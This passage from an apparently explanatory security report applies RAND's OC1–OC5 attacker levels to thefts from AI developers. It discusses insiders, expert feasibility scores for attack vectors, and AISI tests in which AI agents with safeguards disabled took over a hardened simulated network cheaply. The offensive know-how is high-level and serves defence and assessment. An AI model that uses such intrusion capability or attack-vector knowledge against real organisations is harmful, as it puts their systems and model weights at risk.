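The student is an amateur and his spending fits the OC1 team, but his chance of success matches the OC3 team's. A company that filed this attack under OC1 would conclude that SL1 defences should probably have stopped it, even though the attack called for SL3. The full record would be "OC3, at OC1 cost", with AI assistance as the reason for the gap. Without the reruns, the investigators would know only that the agent got in once, which could have been luck.

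The numbers are made up, but the situation is now plausible. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI systems of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than those of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, participants mostly struggled even with AI help and almost never succeeded at the harder challenges.

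### Insiders

Nevo and colleagues cover "insider threats within the organization" in a separate sentence of the OC3 definition. They describe these insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, as having significant access but far fewer resources and much less expertise than the ten-person team. If spending decided the level, most insiders would be at OC1, so their access must account for their placement at OC3.

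RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against each costs a similar amount, and some measures work against both. For example, giving fewer people access to the weights reduces the damage either group could cause, because an outsider who has taken over an employee's account or computer can do what that employee can do. SL3 also includes measures that help mainly against one group or the other, so a company that worries only about criminals also pays for some protection against its own staff.

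This overlap suggests an argument for the placement based on capability, although RAND doesn't make it. Ten professionals may spend months gaining access that a trusted employee already has. The professionals would still know more about breaking into systems, but the employee would know more about the company and attract less suspicion, so it isn't obvious who would be more likely to succeed.

The argument is limited because an insider's capability depends on the employer, while hackers take their skills from one target to the next. A researcher who can copy the weights unsupervised may be more dangerous to her employer than a foreign intelligence agency, but the same person might be unable to steal anything from a company that requires several people to approve any access. If capability alone set the level, hers would change whenever the company changed its permissions, but Nevo and colleagues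 keep her at OC3 regardless.

Insiders are also hard to reconcile with the rule that each level includes the capacities of the levels below. Taken strictly, the rule means every OC4 operation has whatever an OC3 insider has, but a foreign agency doesn't normally start with someone on the research team and would have to recruit a team member or get someone hired. The experts gave bribery the same feasibility score at OC3 and OC4, so an agency can probably find a willing employee, but it will spend time and take risks that the insider doesn't.

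So the single scale fails as a ranking of attackers by strength once insiders are included. Insiders are much less of a problem when the scale is used to guide defence, because a company that has prepared properly for OC4 has also prepared for insiders. An assessor can make the label unambiguous by writing "OC3 insider" or "OC3 external".

OC3's sentence on insiders also doesn't cover those with limited access, such as a caterer with a door pass. It describes people with significant access, while OC1 and OC2 cover only attackers with no earlier access to the organisation, so none of the definitions really fits him. RAND notes that SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. OC3 is therefore the safer choice for the caterer, even though it probably overstates what he could do.

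The insider sentence doesn't cover former employees, because they are not "within the organization". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat them as a separate risk to an AI company's techniques, which people can carry away in their heads. Their experts thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit this. An amateur who gets a secret out of a talkative former employee has run an OC1 operation, however valuable the secret. If an employee lets something slip at a party, there is no operation to classify until somebody tries to use the information.

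### The recorder at OpenAI

An arrest in October 2026 shows how the insider rule works in practice. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room on about September 30. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They say he had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings, which often dealt with confidential research and strategy. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty on November 6. Everything below about his part is an allegation.

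The charge concerns conversations, not model weights, so the 2026 adaptation of the framework to techniques and know-how is the closer match. It uses the same five levels.

The allegations in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) involve only one person, the recorder, a second similar device in a bag, some queries about meeting rooms, and questions to a chatbot about building a recorder. None of this takes the operation above OC1 in staff or skill, and there is no sign that it cost more than $1,000. But if the allegations are true, the operation relied on an employee's ability to move around the building, and the OC1 definition excludes anyone who already has access to the organisation. His access fell well short of a senior researcher's, since he wasn't allowed in the room. The case therefore falls in the gap between OC2 and the insider sentence.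 "OC3 insider" is the best label available, though it reflects the defences OpenAI needed more than the strength of the attack.

The answer under the actor reading would have changed as the court case went on. In October, prosecutors cited the engineer's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also alleged that the Saudi government had originally paid for his wife and son's one-way flights, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyer replied that this person was a relative by marriage, 凤凰网 reported. Based on the prosecutors' account, someone using the actor reading might well have chosen OC4.

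In late November a judge approved his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported that the defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors objected that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. Someone using the actor reading would have moved the case back down to OC3 at this point, although nobody had learned anything new about the recorder.

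If evidence of a foreign sponsor appeared, the level would depend on what the sponsor had contributed. Intercepted company messages or a large staff working on the recordings might make one engineer comparable to the OC4 team, but plane tickets would not. An acquittal might not change the level. Somebody hid a recorder in a restricted room, and if it was another employee, the operation would still be "OC3 insider". An assessor would need to go back to step 2 and compare the operation with the reference teams only if an outsider had got into the building.

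### How operations turn back into attackers

People who use the levels, including those who wrote them, tend to slip back into treating them as kinds of attacker. Nevo and colleagues explain their feasibility scores as the chance that "a single operation" succeeds, but the note under the scores refers to "a single arbitrary actor". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call OC1 the least capable "adversary class". Irregular, the security company that Lahav runs, summarises the levels in Nevo and colleagues as "attacker operational capacities", ranging from criminals to nation-states.

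Someone who refers to an "OC3 actor" usually means an attacker whose strongest operations reach OC3. This shorthand is mostly harmless, because a defender who can stop those operations can also stop the attacker's weaker ones, but it causes problems when people count attacks.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, first presents the levels as a classification of operations, then uses them to label whole scenarios, such as "OC3 Ransomware". It estimates a scenario's yearly damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. In such a calculation, one level has to describe every attempt the attackers make.

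Suppose a gang makes 20 low-priority attempts in a year and one serious one. Only the serious attempt is OC3. If a modeller treats the gang as an OC3 attacker making 21 attempts, each with an OC3 chance of success, the model will have 21 times too many OC3 attacks. The modeller can avoid this by counting only the attempts to which the gang commits its full resources. The experts who supplied estimates for Murray and colleagues may have had only such attempts in mind. If so, the loose label doesn't affect the numbers.

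The actor reading also makes it harder to notice the effect of AI. The student in the invented case is still an amateur after he pays for the agent, so anyone who classifies attacks by type of attacker will put both his unaided and his assisted attempts in OC1.

With OC5, people are more likely to replace the description of the attacking team with a ranking. In an online discussion of AI security plans, one commenter wanted companies to withstand a "top 3 priority" Chinese effort to steal their weights. Another participant took this to mean one of the Chinese state's top three priorities overall, comparable to its own survival. The commenter explained that he meant the three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year, and quoted the OC5 definition as the precise version.

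His ranking resembles Nevo and colleagues' example, the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. But it leaves out the reference team, the fixed part of the definition. If a state doubled its spending on cyberattacks, its top three would probably become more capable, while the OC5 team would still have 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Weaker states also have a top three, which may be well within OC4.

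The commenter did specify a probability and a time period, which the RAND definitions lack. He wanted an 80 to 90 percent chance that the theft would fail over two years. This made his standard definite enough to argue about, and the other participant replied that no set of measures could meet it for a file in daily use.

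## Using the expert scores to see what separates the levels

To judge an operation by its capability, an assessor has to estimate how likely each reference team would have been to succeed. Nevo and colleagues published such estimates for one kind of target. They scored the feasibility of 38 attack vectors at all five OC levels, giving 190 scores in total. Each score from 1 to 5 covers a range of 20 percentage points in the chance of success, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5.

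### What a score measures

The experts imagined the victim as an average technology company, which has SL1 defences. But if a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they had to assume that the company has that defence. So the rows don't all describe the same company, and none describes a well-defended AI developer.

An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if several steps remain. Taking over a random office device with no useful permissions doesn't count. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of stealing the weights. If a theft needs three separate steps and each has a 70 percent chance, the whole attempt succeeds about 34 percent of the time. An attacker with several routes would do better, but the table doesn't cover combinations of vectors.

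RAND asked the experts to combine in each score whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to. This explains some otherwise odd scores. A military takeover of the building scores 1 at OC4 and only 2 at OC5. RAND thinks a state would not find this too difficult, but it would be enormously expensive and would probably provoke retaliation, so the low scores mostly reflect reluctance. Mistakes in a company's security settings score 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 from OC1 to OC5. These scores barely rise, probably because even an attacker with a thousand experts can't exploit a mistake the company hasn't made.

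### How RAND collected the scores

RAND collected initial estimates, then refined the scores by showing the experts drafts and holding workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

That was a sensible use of busy people's time, but it makes an unchanged score hard to interpret. Everyone may have agreed with it, or hardly anyone may have looked at it, and the table doesn't show how many experts commented on each row. People who see a draft number also tend to stay close to it.

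The published scores are rounded, and because some experts gave ranges or verbal comments, RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a mathematical average. RAND also rejected opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a type of attacker couldn't do something it had already done several times. This correction mostly raises scores, because known cases can prove only that an attack is possible, not that it is impossible.

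### Where each vector becomes feasible

The next table sorts all 38 vectors by the lowest OC level at which they score above 1, the threshold for a countermeasure under RAND's rule.

| Level | Vectors added | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | Flaws with an available fix; reported flaws without a full fix; social engineering (manipulating staff); password guessing; exposed passwords and keys; expanding existing access; security misconfigurations; poorly protected extra copies of data; prompts that make a model run code; planted portable devices |
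| OC2 | 5 | Individual zero-days; flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; compromised machine-learning components; compromised services and equipment; compromised outside code |
| OC3 | 14 | Zero-days at scale; flaws in encryption or authentication; flaws in access-control code; secrets that undermine a security protocol; weaker alternative ways to log in; model distillation (training a copy on the model's answers); reaching networks cut off from the internet; eavesdropping; direct physical access; access to devices elsewhere; vendors with access to information; bribes; extortion; access approved by the organisation |
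| OC4 | 8 | Deliberate backdoors in security products; model extraction (working out weights from a model's answers); signals leaking from hardware; evading physical access controls; breaking hardware protection; armed break-in; candidate placement; leverage over the organisation |
| OC5 | 1 | Military takeover |

Nearly every attack at OC1 exploits software, careless staff or poor security practices. The exception is a physical attack, planting portable devices near a target. RAND found a suitable device on sale for $180, well within the OC1 budget.

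The five vectors added at OC2 are all attacks on software, though one of them, "services and equipment", also covers hardware. Its score of 2 probably reflects the software part, because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later consulted thought that OC1 and OC2 attackers would find hardware suppliers much harder to compromise. A lone professional therefore gains several new ways into a computer system, but still scores 1 on every vector that involves bribing, threatening or placing a person.

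OC3 adds the most vectors and the widest variety, including some of the first attacks on people and buildings and four ways of getting around a company's access controls. Six of the eight vectors added at OC4 are physical, human or institutional, and the other two are deliberate backdoors and model extraction. Even a backdoor often depends on influence over whoever designs the product, which a state is more likely to have than a criminal group.

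RAND's own counts differ slightly from the nine in the table. Its discussion of the scores mentions eight vectors that are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, while its summary says that about a dozen are infeasible for nonstate attackers. Eight is correct if only vectors feasible for OC4 are counted, so RAND may have left out military takeover.

The countermeasures in the higher security levels illustrate the rule. Leverage over an organisation, for example through investments, first scores above 1 at OC4, and RAND asks companies to vet their investors at SL4. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, and companies need a programme for detecting insider threats at SL3.

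### Three rows in detail

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first row covers an attacker who finds or buys a zero-day to use against the target. The chance of success rises most from OC2 to OC3, from 20–40 percent to 60–80 percent. This fits the reference teams' budgets, and an OC3 team also has months to look for a flaw itself. Zero-days weren't especially rare either. RAND cites Google's Project Zero, which had recorded an average of 30 a year since 2014 that attackers were using before their official discovery. The real number must be higher, since nobody detects all of them.

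OC4 and OC5 have the same score for using a single zero-day, and OC3 scores only one point lower. An investigator who finds that an attacker used one has therefore learned little about which of these three levels the operation was.

The second row covers an attacker with a steady supply of zero-days, which are flaws the public doesn't know about. The biggest increase in this row comes one level later, from OC3 to OC4. A gang can buy several zero-days, but RAND thinks a state with many security researchers could reasonably easily pass a reporting law like China's. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it knows about or keep them for its own use.

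This row also shows that RAND didn't apply its rule mechanically. Zero-days at scale have a score of 2 at OC3, so under the rule the defences against them should begin at SL3. But RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3 and four at SL4, and gives attackers' access to large numbers of zero-days as a reason for requiring four. It seems to have given more weight to the score of 4 at OC4 than to the score of 2 at OC3.

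Candidate placement means training someone to become a strong job applicant and then getting them hired by the target. Of the three, it most clearly separates criminal operations from state ones, scoring 1 up to OC3, 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as costly but highly effective. An agency that does this regularly can draw on people it trained long before it chose the target, so much of the cost falls outside the operation's budget. If a company discovers a planted employee, the attacker is most likely at OC4 or above. The company can't rule out OC3, because a score of 1 still allows a chance of up to 20 percent.

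Assessors need to be careful when inferring an attacker's level from an attack, because the scores estimate how likely a team at a given level is to succeed but don't show how many teams at that level are trying. Suppose 50 OC2 operations and five OC4 operations each try to use a zero-day against similar companies. With chances of 30 and 90 percent, about 15 of the OC2 operations and four or five of the OC4 operations succeed. Each OC4 operation is three times as likely to succeed, but a successful attack is still more likely to have come from OC2. Assessors should also use any other evidence they have about the operation, such as its length or the number of people involved.

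### How far apart the levels are

The average scores show a larger difference between OC4 and OC5 than a count of feasible vectors does. Only one more vector first becomes feasible at OC5, so the two levels look almost the same by that count.

| Level | Vectors scoring above 1 | Vectors scoring 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 | 1.3 |
| OC2 | 15 | 0 | 1.6 |
| OC3 | 29 | 2 | 2.7 |
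| OC4 | 37 | 9 | 3.4 |
| OC5 | 38 | 20 | 4.2 |

By this measure, OC1 and OC2 are very close. They have the same score in 29 of the 38 rows and differ by one point in the other nine. The largest gap is between OC2 and OC3, where scores increase in 28 rows. Bribery and extortion both go from 1 to 4, the biggest increases in the table. Placing an operation at OC2 when it belongs at OC3 is therefore a more serious mistake than confusing OC1 with OC2.

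OC5 teams can do few things that OC4 teams can't, but they are more likely to succeed at attacks that both can attempt. Their scores are higher than OC4 scores in 24 rows. The largest increases are in physical access and human intelligence, where the average across 12 rows rises from 3.0 to 4.3. The average for the 15 rows that RAND counts as conventional digital security rises only from 3.8 to 4.2.

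The scores may understate how much better an OC5 team is at hacking than an OC4 team. The scale stops at 5, and the victim has only SL1 defences, so an OC4 team already has the top score in six of those 15 rows. An OC5 team could be much better at the same attacks without scoring higher. The definition of OC5 describes expertise years ahead of the public, and the scores don't measure how much this expertise would help against a company at SL4.

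The expert scores estimate how well an OC4 team would do against SL1 defences, which helps to identify what SL4 must cover. They don't cover the same team's attacks on a company that has put the SL4 measures in place, so they don't show that the security levels work.

### Weak points in the scores

RAND describes the attacker behind each score in two ways. In the note under the table, the attacker is an arbitrary member of the level, but in the longer instructions it is the member most capable of that attack. At OC1, an arbitrary attacker might be a beginner with no relevant skill, while the most capable one would be as good as the reference team.

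The experts received the longer instructions, so the second description is probably the better guide to what they had in mind. Under that description, a column doesn't describe any single attacker. At OC3, the 4 for individual zero-days presumably reflects a skilled criminal team, while the high score for expanding existing access might reflect a trusted employee. Few real attackers would match both scores. This may explain part of the large gap between OC2 and OC3, because OC3 takes the higher score of two very different groups in every row. For a company that knows it is facing outsiders, some of the OC3 scores are too high.

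The cut-off at 1 is also a problem because 28 of the 38 vectors enter the list with a score of exactly 2, so a small change in expert opinion could move many of them to a higher level. If RAND had required a score of at least 3, meaning a chance of success of 40 percent or more, the numbers added from OC1 to OC5 would have been 3, 2, 14, 10 and 7. Two vectors, military takeover and deliberate backdoors, would not have qualified at any level. OC3 would still have added the most, so that result is fairly robust, but the finding that OC5 adds almost nothing is much less robust.

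A score of 1 also does not mean that an attack is impossible, even though RAND calls such vectors "likely infeasible". The score could stand for a 1 percent or a 19 percent chance of success. RAND warned the experts that small chances add up over many attempts, but its rule for choosing countermeasures does not account for the number of attempts.

Nevo and colleagues also report that expert opinions varied little on conventional digital attacks, but widely on physical attacks, human intelligence, supply chains and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. Zero-days at scale and signals leaking from hardware were especially controversial. Most experts agreed that nobody could be very certain about attack vectors specific to AI.

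These disagreements, together with the weaker consensus on OC4 and OC5, matter most at the boundary between OC3 and OC4. Six of the eight vectors added at OC4 are in the disputed categories, and a seventh, model extraction, is specific to AI. The table gives only one number per cell, so a 3 that everyone accepted looks the same as a 3 that averages a 1 and a 5. An assessor who relies on a physical or human vector to put an operation at OC4 should have other evidence as well.

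RAND thought the scores were more likely to underestimate the threat than readers might assume. Experts can't score attacks they don't know about, and states keep most of their best operations secret. RAND also mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal the weights unnoticed. A company would find it much harder to protect them from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against the company, since it can act openly on its own territory.

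Finally, the scores describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND put an asterisk on seven vectors whose nature it thought could change very rapidly: all five AI-specific vectors, social engineering, and password guessing. Neither zero-day row has an asterisk, although Clinton of Anthropic was already worried that attackers would soon find flaws much more easily. So the lack of an asterisk is weak evidence that a score is still right, particularly if the attacker used AI.

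### The 2025 scores

The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 also rated 44 attack vectors against AI techniques and know-how. The ratings were gathered through worksheets, a two-day workshop in San Francisco and interviews with eight people. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human intelligence and three in hardware security, which both matter a great deal at OC4 and OC5. The ratings were already more than a year old when the report came out in July 2026.

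Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 of their vectors as inherited from the 2024 list and six as new, but only about 30 clearly match a row in the 2024 table. Zero-days at scale, password guessing, deliberate backdoors and model distillation are among the 2024 vectors that have no row of their own in the newer list, which therefore has no newer estimate for zero-days at scale.

The experts also answered a different kind of question, according to the method chapter. They rated each vector yes or no, and RAND combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The findings chapter instead describes ratings from 1 to 5 and says the method followed the 2024 one with some changes. If the method chapter is right, a high score mainly shows that many experts considered an attack feasible. Suppose all 20 experts thought an attack had a 30 percent chance of success and answered yes.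 The attack could score 5 on the new scale but would score 2 on the old one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name several vectors that the experts thought feasible even for OC1 attackers: exposed credentials, misconfigurations, social engineering, compromised software suppliers and risks from former employees. They say these work mainly because of human and organisational failures at the target, so the attacker needs little technical skill. The first three already scored 2 or 3 at OC1 in 2024. Compromised outside code scored only 1, so the level needed to use it seems to have dropped from OC2 to OC1. Attackers may have become better at this, but the change in method could also explain the drop.

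The contrast is even greater for human intelligence. In 2024, all five vectors in that category scored 1 at both OC1 and OC2. In 2025, the experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level. Much of the difference probably comes from what the attacker wants to steal. An employee can give away a useful technique in a short conversation but can't pass on terabytes of model weights that way. An assessor should therefore check what the attacker was trying to steal before using either set of results.

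The 2025 exercise addressed one gap in the earlier scores by having experts rate the countermeasures as well as the attacks. RAND compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strong, but it did not publish those comparisons or the feasibility scores for each level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing sensitive information between teams and contains no scores. The 2024 table remains the only published set of RAND scores for all five levels.

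## Re-estimating OC1 to OC3 when the attacker uses AI

RAND's 2024 scores are estimates of what each reference team could do with the tools of that time. An attacker who hands work to an AI agent may get the same result with fewer people, less skill or less time, so an assessor has to work out how much of a reference team the agent replaced. At OC1 to OC3, this mostly means accounting for labour and money. State resources, which an AI subscription doesn't provide, matter only from OC4 upwards.

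### Converting AI help into a level

These steps extend the general procedure for placing an operation. The assessor starts them after deciding what counts as the operation and whether an insider took part.

1. List what the AI replaced, taking skill, headcount and time separately. An agent that drafts messages for a professional saves her some time. One that plans and carries out a whole intrusion also replaces skill and colleagues.
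2. Price the AI's work. Add up what the attacker paid for it, including failed attempts on the same target. If the attacker used a stolen account, or ran a model on computers it already owned, write down the normal market price as well.
3. List what the AI left untouched. This usually includes the attacker's earlier access to the target, its servers and accounts, any help from insiders, and everything that requires a person to be somewhere.
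4. Count the people, days and dollars the operation used. This gives its level under the spending reading.
5. Find the least capable reference team, equipped as in 2024, that would have had about the same chance of success against the same defences and from the same starting point. This gives the level under the capability reading.
6. Report both levels, along with the model, the date and the part of the attack that the evidence covers.

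The price in step 2 is often much lower than the cost of the human work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that one of them, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. RAND's OC3 budget comes to about $1,150 per person per working day, so 20 hours would cost around $2,900. A full-length run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, or 3 percent of that.

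The real saving was smaller, because neither model completed the range and prices are comparable only for the same amount of finished work. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, in April 2026.

### A worked case: Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, the network of an imaginary company in which it had planted no weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over the network without human help. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months making the range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold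 for a lot longer."

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median runs that $1,000 would buy | 5 | 2 |

The AI replaced all three kinds of human input. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the agents received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on several technical fields. There is no exact figure for the human hours, but at OC3's daily rate, $168 would pay for about 70 minutes of one professional's time, so the agent was almost certainly cheaper than people.

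AISI started the models on a machine connected to the company's network but gave them no account on that network. A mistake in a router's settings then let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. RAND's OC1 team starts with no access, so the runs began partway through the operation such a team would have to carry out.

The $168 also leaves out everything AISI had in place before the run, including the software around the model and a version of the model with its cyber safeguards disabled. An attacker starting from nothing would pay more.

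Judged by spending, the median run falls within OC1, since one person could launch it for a sixth of the OC1 budget and be done within a day. GPT-6 Astra's slower and more expensive runs also fit within OC1.

The capability reading takes more judgement. A lone professional of 2024 with several weeks would probably have failed on this network more often than not, because the work needed original research in several specialities. Ten experienced professionals with several months would have had a much better chance, especially as nobody was responding to alarms. OC3 is the best estimate and OC2 the next most plausible. Human teams attacking the same network from the same starting point could settle it. An assessor might record the result like this:

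> OC3 for the stage inside the network, at OC1 cost. GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026. Safeguards off, no active defenders, starting access supplied.

The small number of runs is a minor weakness compared with the test conditions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were 80 percent, it would have only about a 7 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, so the true rate is probably higher.

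| Condition | What it prevents one from concluding |
|---|---|
| AISI switched the models' cyber safeguards off | That any customer can buy this attack for $168 |
| Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to incidents | That the attack would succeed against a company with an alert security team |
| The router error gave extra starting access | That the models could have got in from outside |
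| The goal was control of one part of the network | That the models could also find terabytes of weights and remove them unnoticed |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | That success rates at real companies would be similar |
| One Windows protection was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | That a fully updated and protected network would fall as easily |

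Some of these conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack, since Zero Energy had none of the careless staff or forgotten old machines that real companies have. Zorz also notes that AISI thought the results could improve with better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test therefore doesn't give an upper limit on what a skilled person could do with the same model.

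The lack of defenders matters most for the OC3 placement. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on network attack simulations and on finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 percent on evading detection, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost all the improvement over Sol was in getting through defences. If a company's security depends mainly on people noticing intruders, the Zero Energy runs could place the attacker one level too high.

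Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, but the router error and the disabled protection may explain why the two results differ. An assessor shouldn't assume that both organisations use the same standard for "hardened".

### What cheap retries add

When an agent fails, trying again costs little more than the first attempt did. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

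Some real values of *p* are available from tests on the range The Last Ones. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. At 30 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 66 percent in three attempts and 83 percent in five. At 60 percent per attempt, it is 94 percent in three.

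Retries also let an attacker make up for a weaker model by spending more. The next table shows what an 80 percent chance of success would require if each attempt cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, as in the median Zero Energy run.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts needed | Total cost | Time, one after another | Level by spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | $840 | 3 days | OC1 |
| 5% | 32 | $5,376 | 3 weeks | OC2 |
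| 1% | 161 | $27,048 | 15 weeks | Between OC2 and OC3 |

All three attackers are about equally likely to succeed eventually, so they belong at the same level under the capability reading. Step 2 counts failed attempts because pricing only the successful run would give $168 in every row.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make retries even cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length range run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. The OC1 budget would buy 840 runs at the lower price. But more runs don't help if the model always stops at the same obstacle, because *p* is then zero and so is the chance that any run succeeds. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of the 32 in The Last Ones, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

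The independence assumption also fails, less obviously, when some companies are much harder to attack than others. Suppose a model succeeds 60 percent of the time against half of all companies and never against the other half. Its average success rate is 30 percent, so the formula predicts a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Against a company picked at random, the true chance is 50 percent, because repeated attempts don't help against the companies it can't beat. Ten runs on one test network can't reveal this problem, since they all face the same defences.

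Defenders can also end the series of attempts early. Suppose each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and each failure has a 50 percent chance of alerting the company, which then shuts the attacker out permanently. The overall chance of success never exceeds about 46 percent, however many attempts the attacker plans. A real attacker leaves traces that make the next attempt riskier, whereas testers can reset a simulated network after every run.

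The formula can also give too low a figure, because later attempts are more likely to work if earlier ones leave something useful behind. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. An assessor should use the formula as a rough guide, and only after asking whether the failures had a common cause and whether anyone was watching.

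### From OC1 to OC2, skill gives way first

An OC2 attacker has more skill, time, money and infrastructure than an OC1 attacker, and AI can most easily make up for the skill.

In an earlier RAND study, people worked on hacking challenges for up to eight hours with the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Sperisen and colleagues followed up by giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the humans did little besides deal with frozen processes.

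The models improved between those studies, and the agent also carried out the steps that chatbot users had to perform themselves. The comparison can't separate these two effects, but it gives assessors a reason to ask whether an amateur used a chatbot or an agent, and not to treat "used AI" as a single category.

AISI grades its short hacking tasks by human experience, so its results give a rough measure of the skill a model supplies. Apprentice tasks correspond to one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks to three to ten, and expert tasks to more than ten. RAND's "broadly capable" OC2 attacker seems closest to a practitioner. AISI reported that Mythos Preview had a 73 percent success rate on expert tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. By the spring of 2026, then, a model had more skill on isolated tasks than an OC2 attacker needs.

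Time stops limiting the attacker soon after skill does, since hours of agent work can replace weeks of learning and trial and error. Personal infrastructure remains a limit for longer, but it was never much of an obstacle, and an agent can write many of the tools it includes.

Even before AI agents, OC1 and OC2 differed so little that experts gave them nearly identical scores. Under the capability reading, an assessor should now start at OC2 for an amateur who has a capable agent and faces a purely technical target. The assessor can lower the rating if the agent was weak or contributed little, or raise it if the agent did as well as a whole team. The challenges in the RAND study had no active defenders, so success on them is not enough to justify OC3.

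### From OC2 to OC3, headcount gives way first

The OC3 team has ten people and months to work, or roughly 6,900 working hours in total. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 could pay for 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the Zero Energy price, or about 900 hours of agent work, and could run many of them at once. If an agent did in one hour what a professional does in eight, the lone attacker would have as much labour as the OC3 team. Nobody knows the actual ratio for attacks on real companies, but the attacker doesn't need to match all ten people to gain most of the benefit of having colleagues.

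The expert-task results suggest that AI can substitute for experience at nearly the same time. But an agent can have an OC3 professional's skill and still be unable to replace an OC3 team. A team also checks its members' mistakes, remembers what happened last month and decides when to stop. Doing these things over a long operation takes a different ability from solving short tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by only four months on short tasks but by almost seven on cyber ranges, though AISI regarded the range comparison as weaker evidence.

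An OC3 team's third advantage was that it could buy tools a lone attacker could not afford, such as zero-days at $10,000 or more. AI has made a related kind of tool much cheaper, namely exploits for flaws whose fixes have been published but have not yet reached users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that GLM 5.3 built working exploits of this kind for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as a controlled test.

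Such an exploit isn't a full substitute for a zero-day because it stops working on any computer that installs the update. The attacker may have only days to use it, while a zero-day typically stays secret for years. RAND's price range also covers many products besides browsers. Still, a $1,000 tool uses up the whole OC1 budget but only a tenth of the OC2 budget, so an OC2 attacker could buy several and still pay for the rest of the operation.

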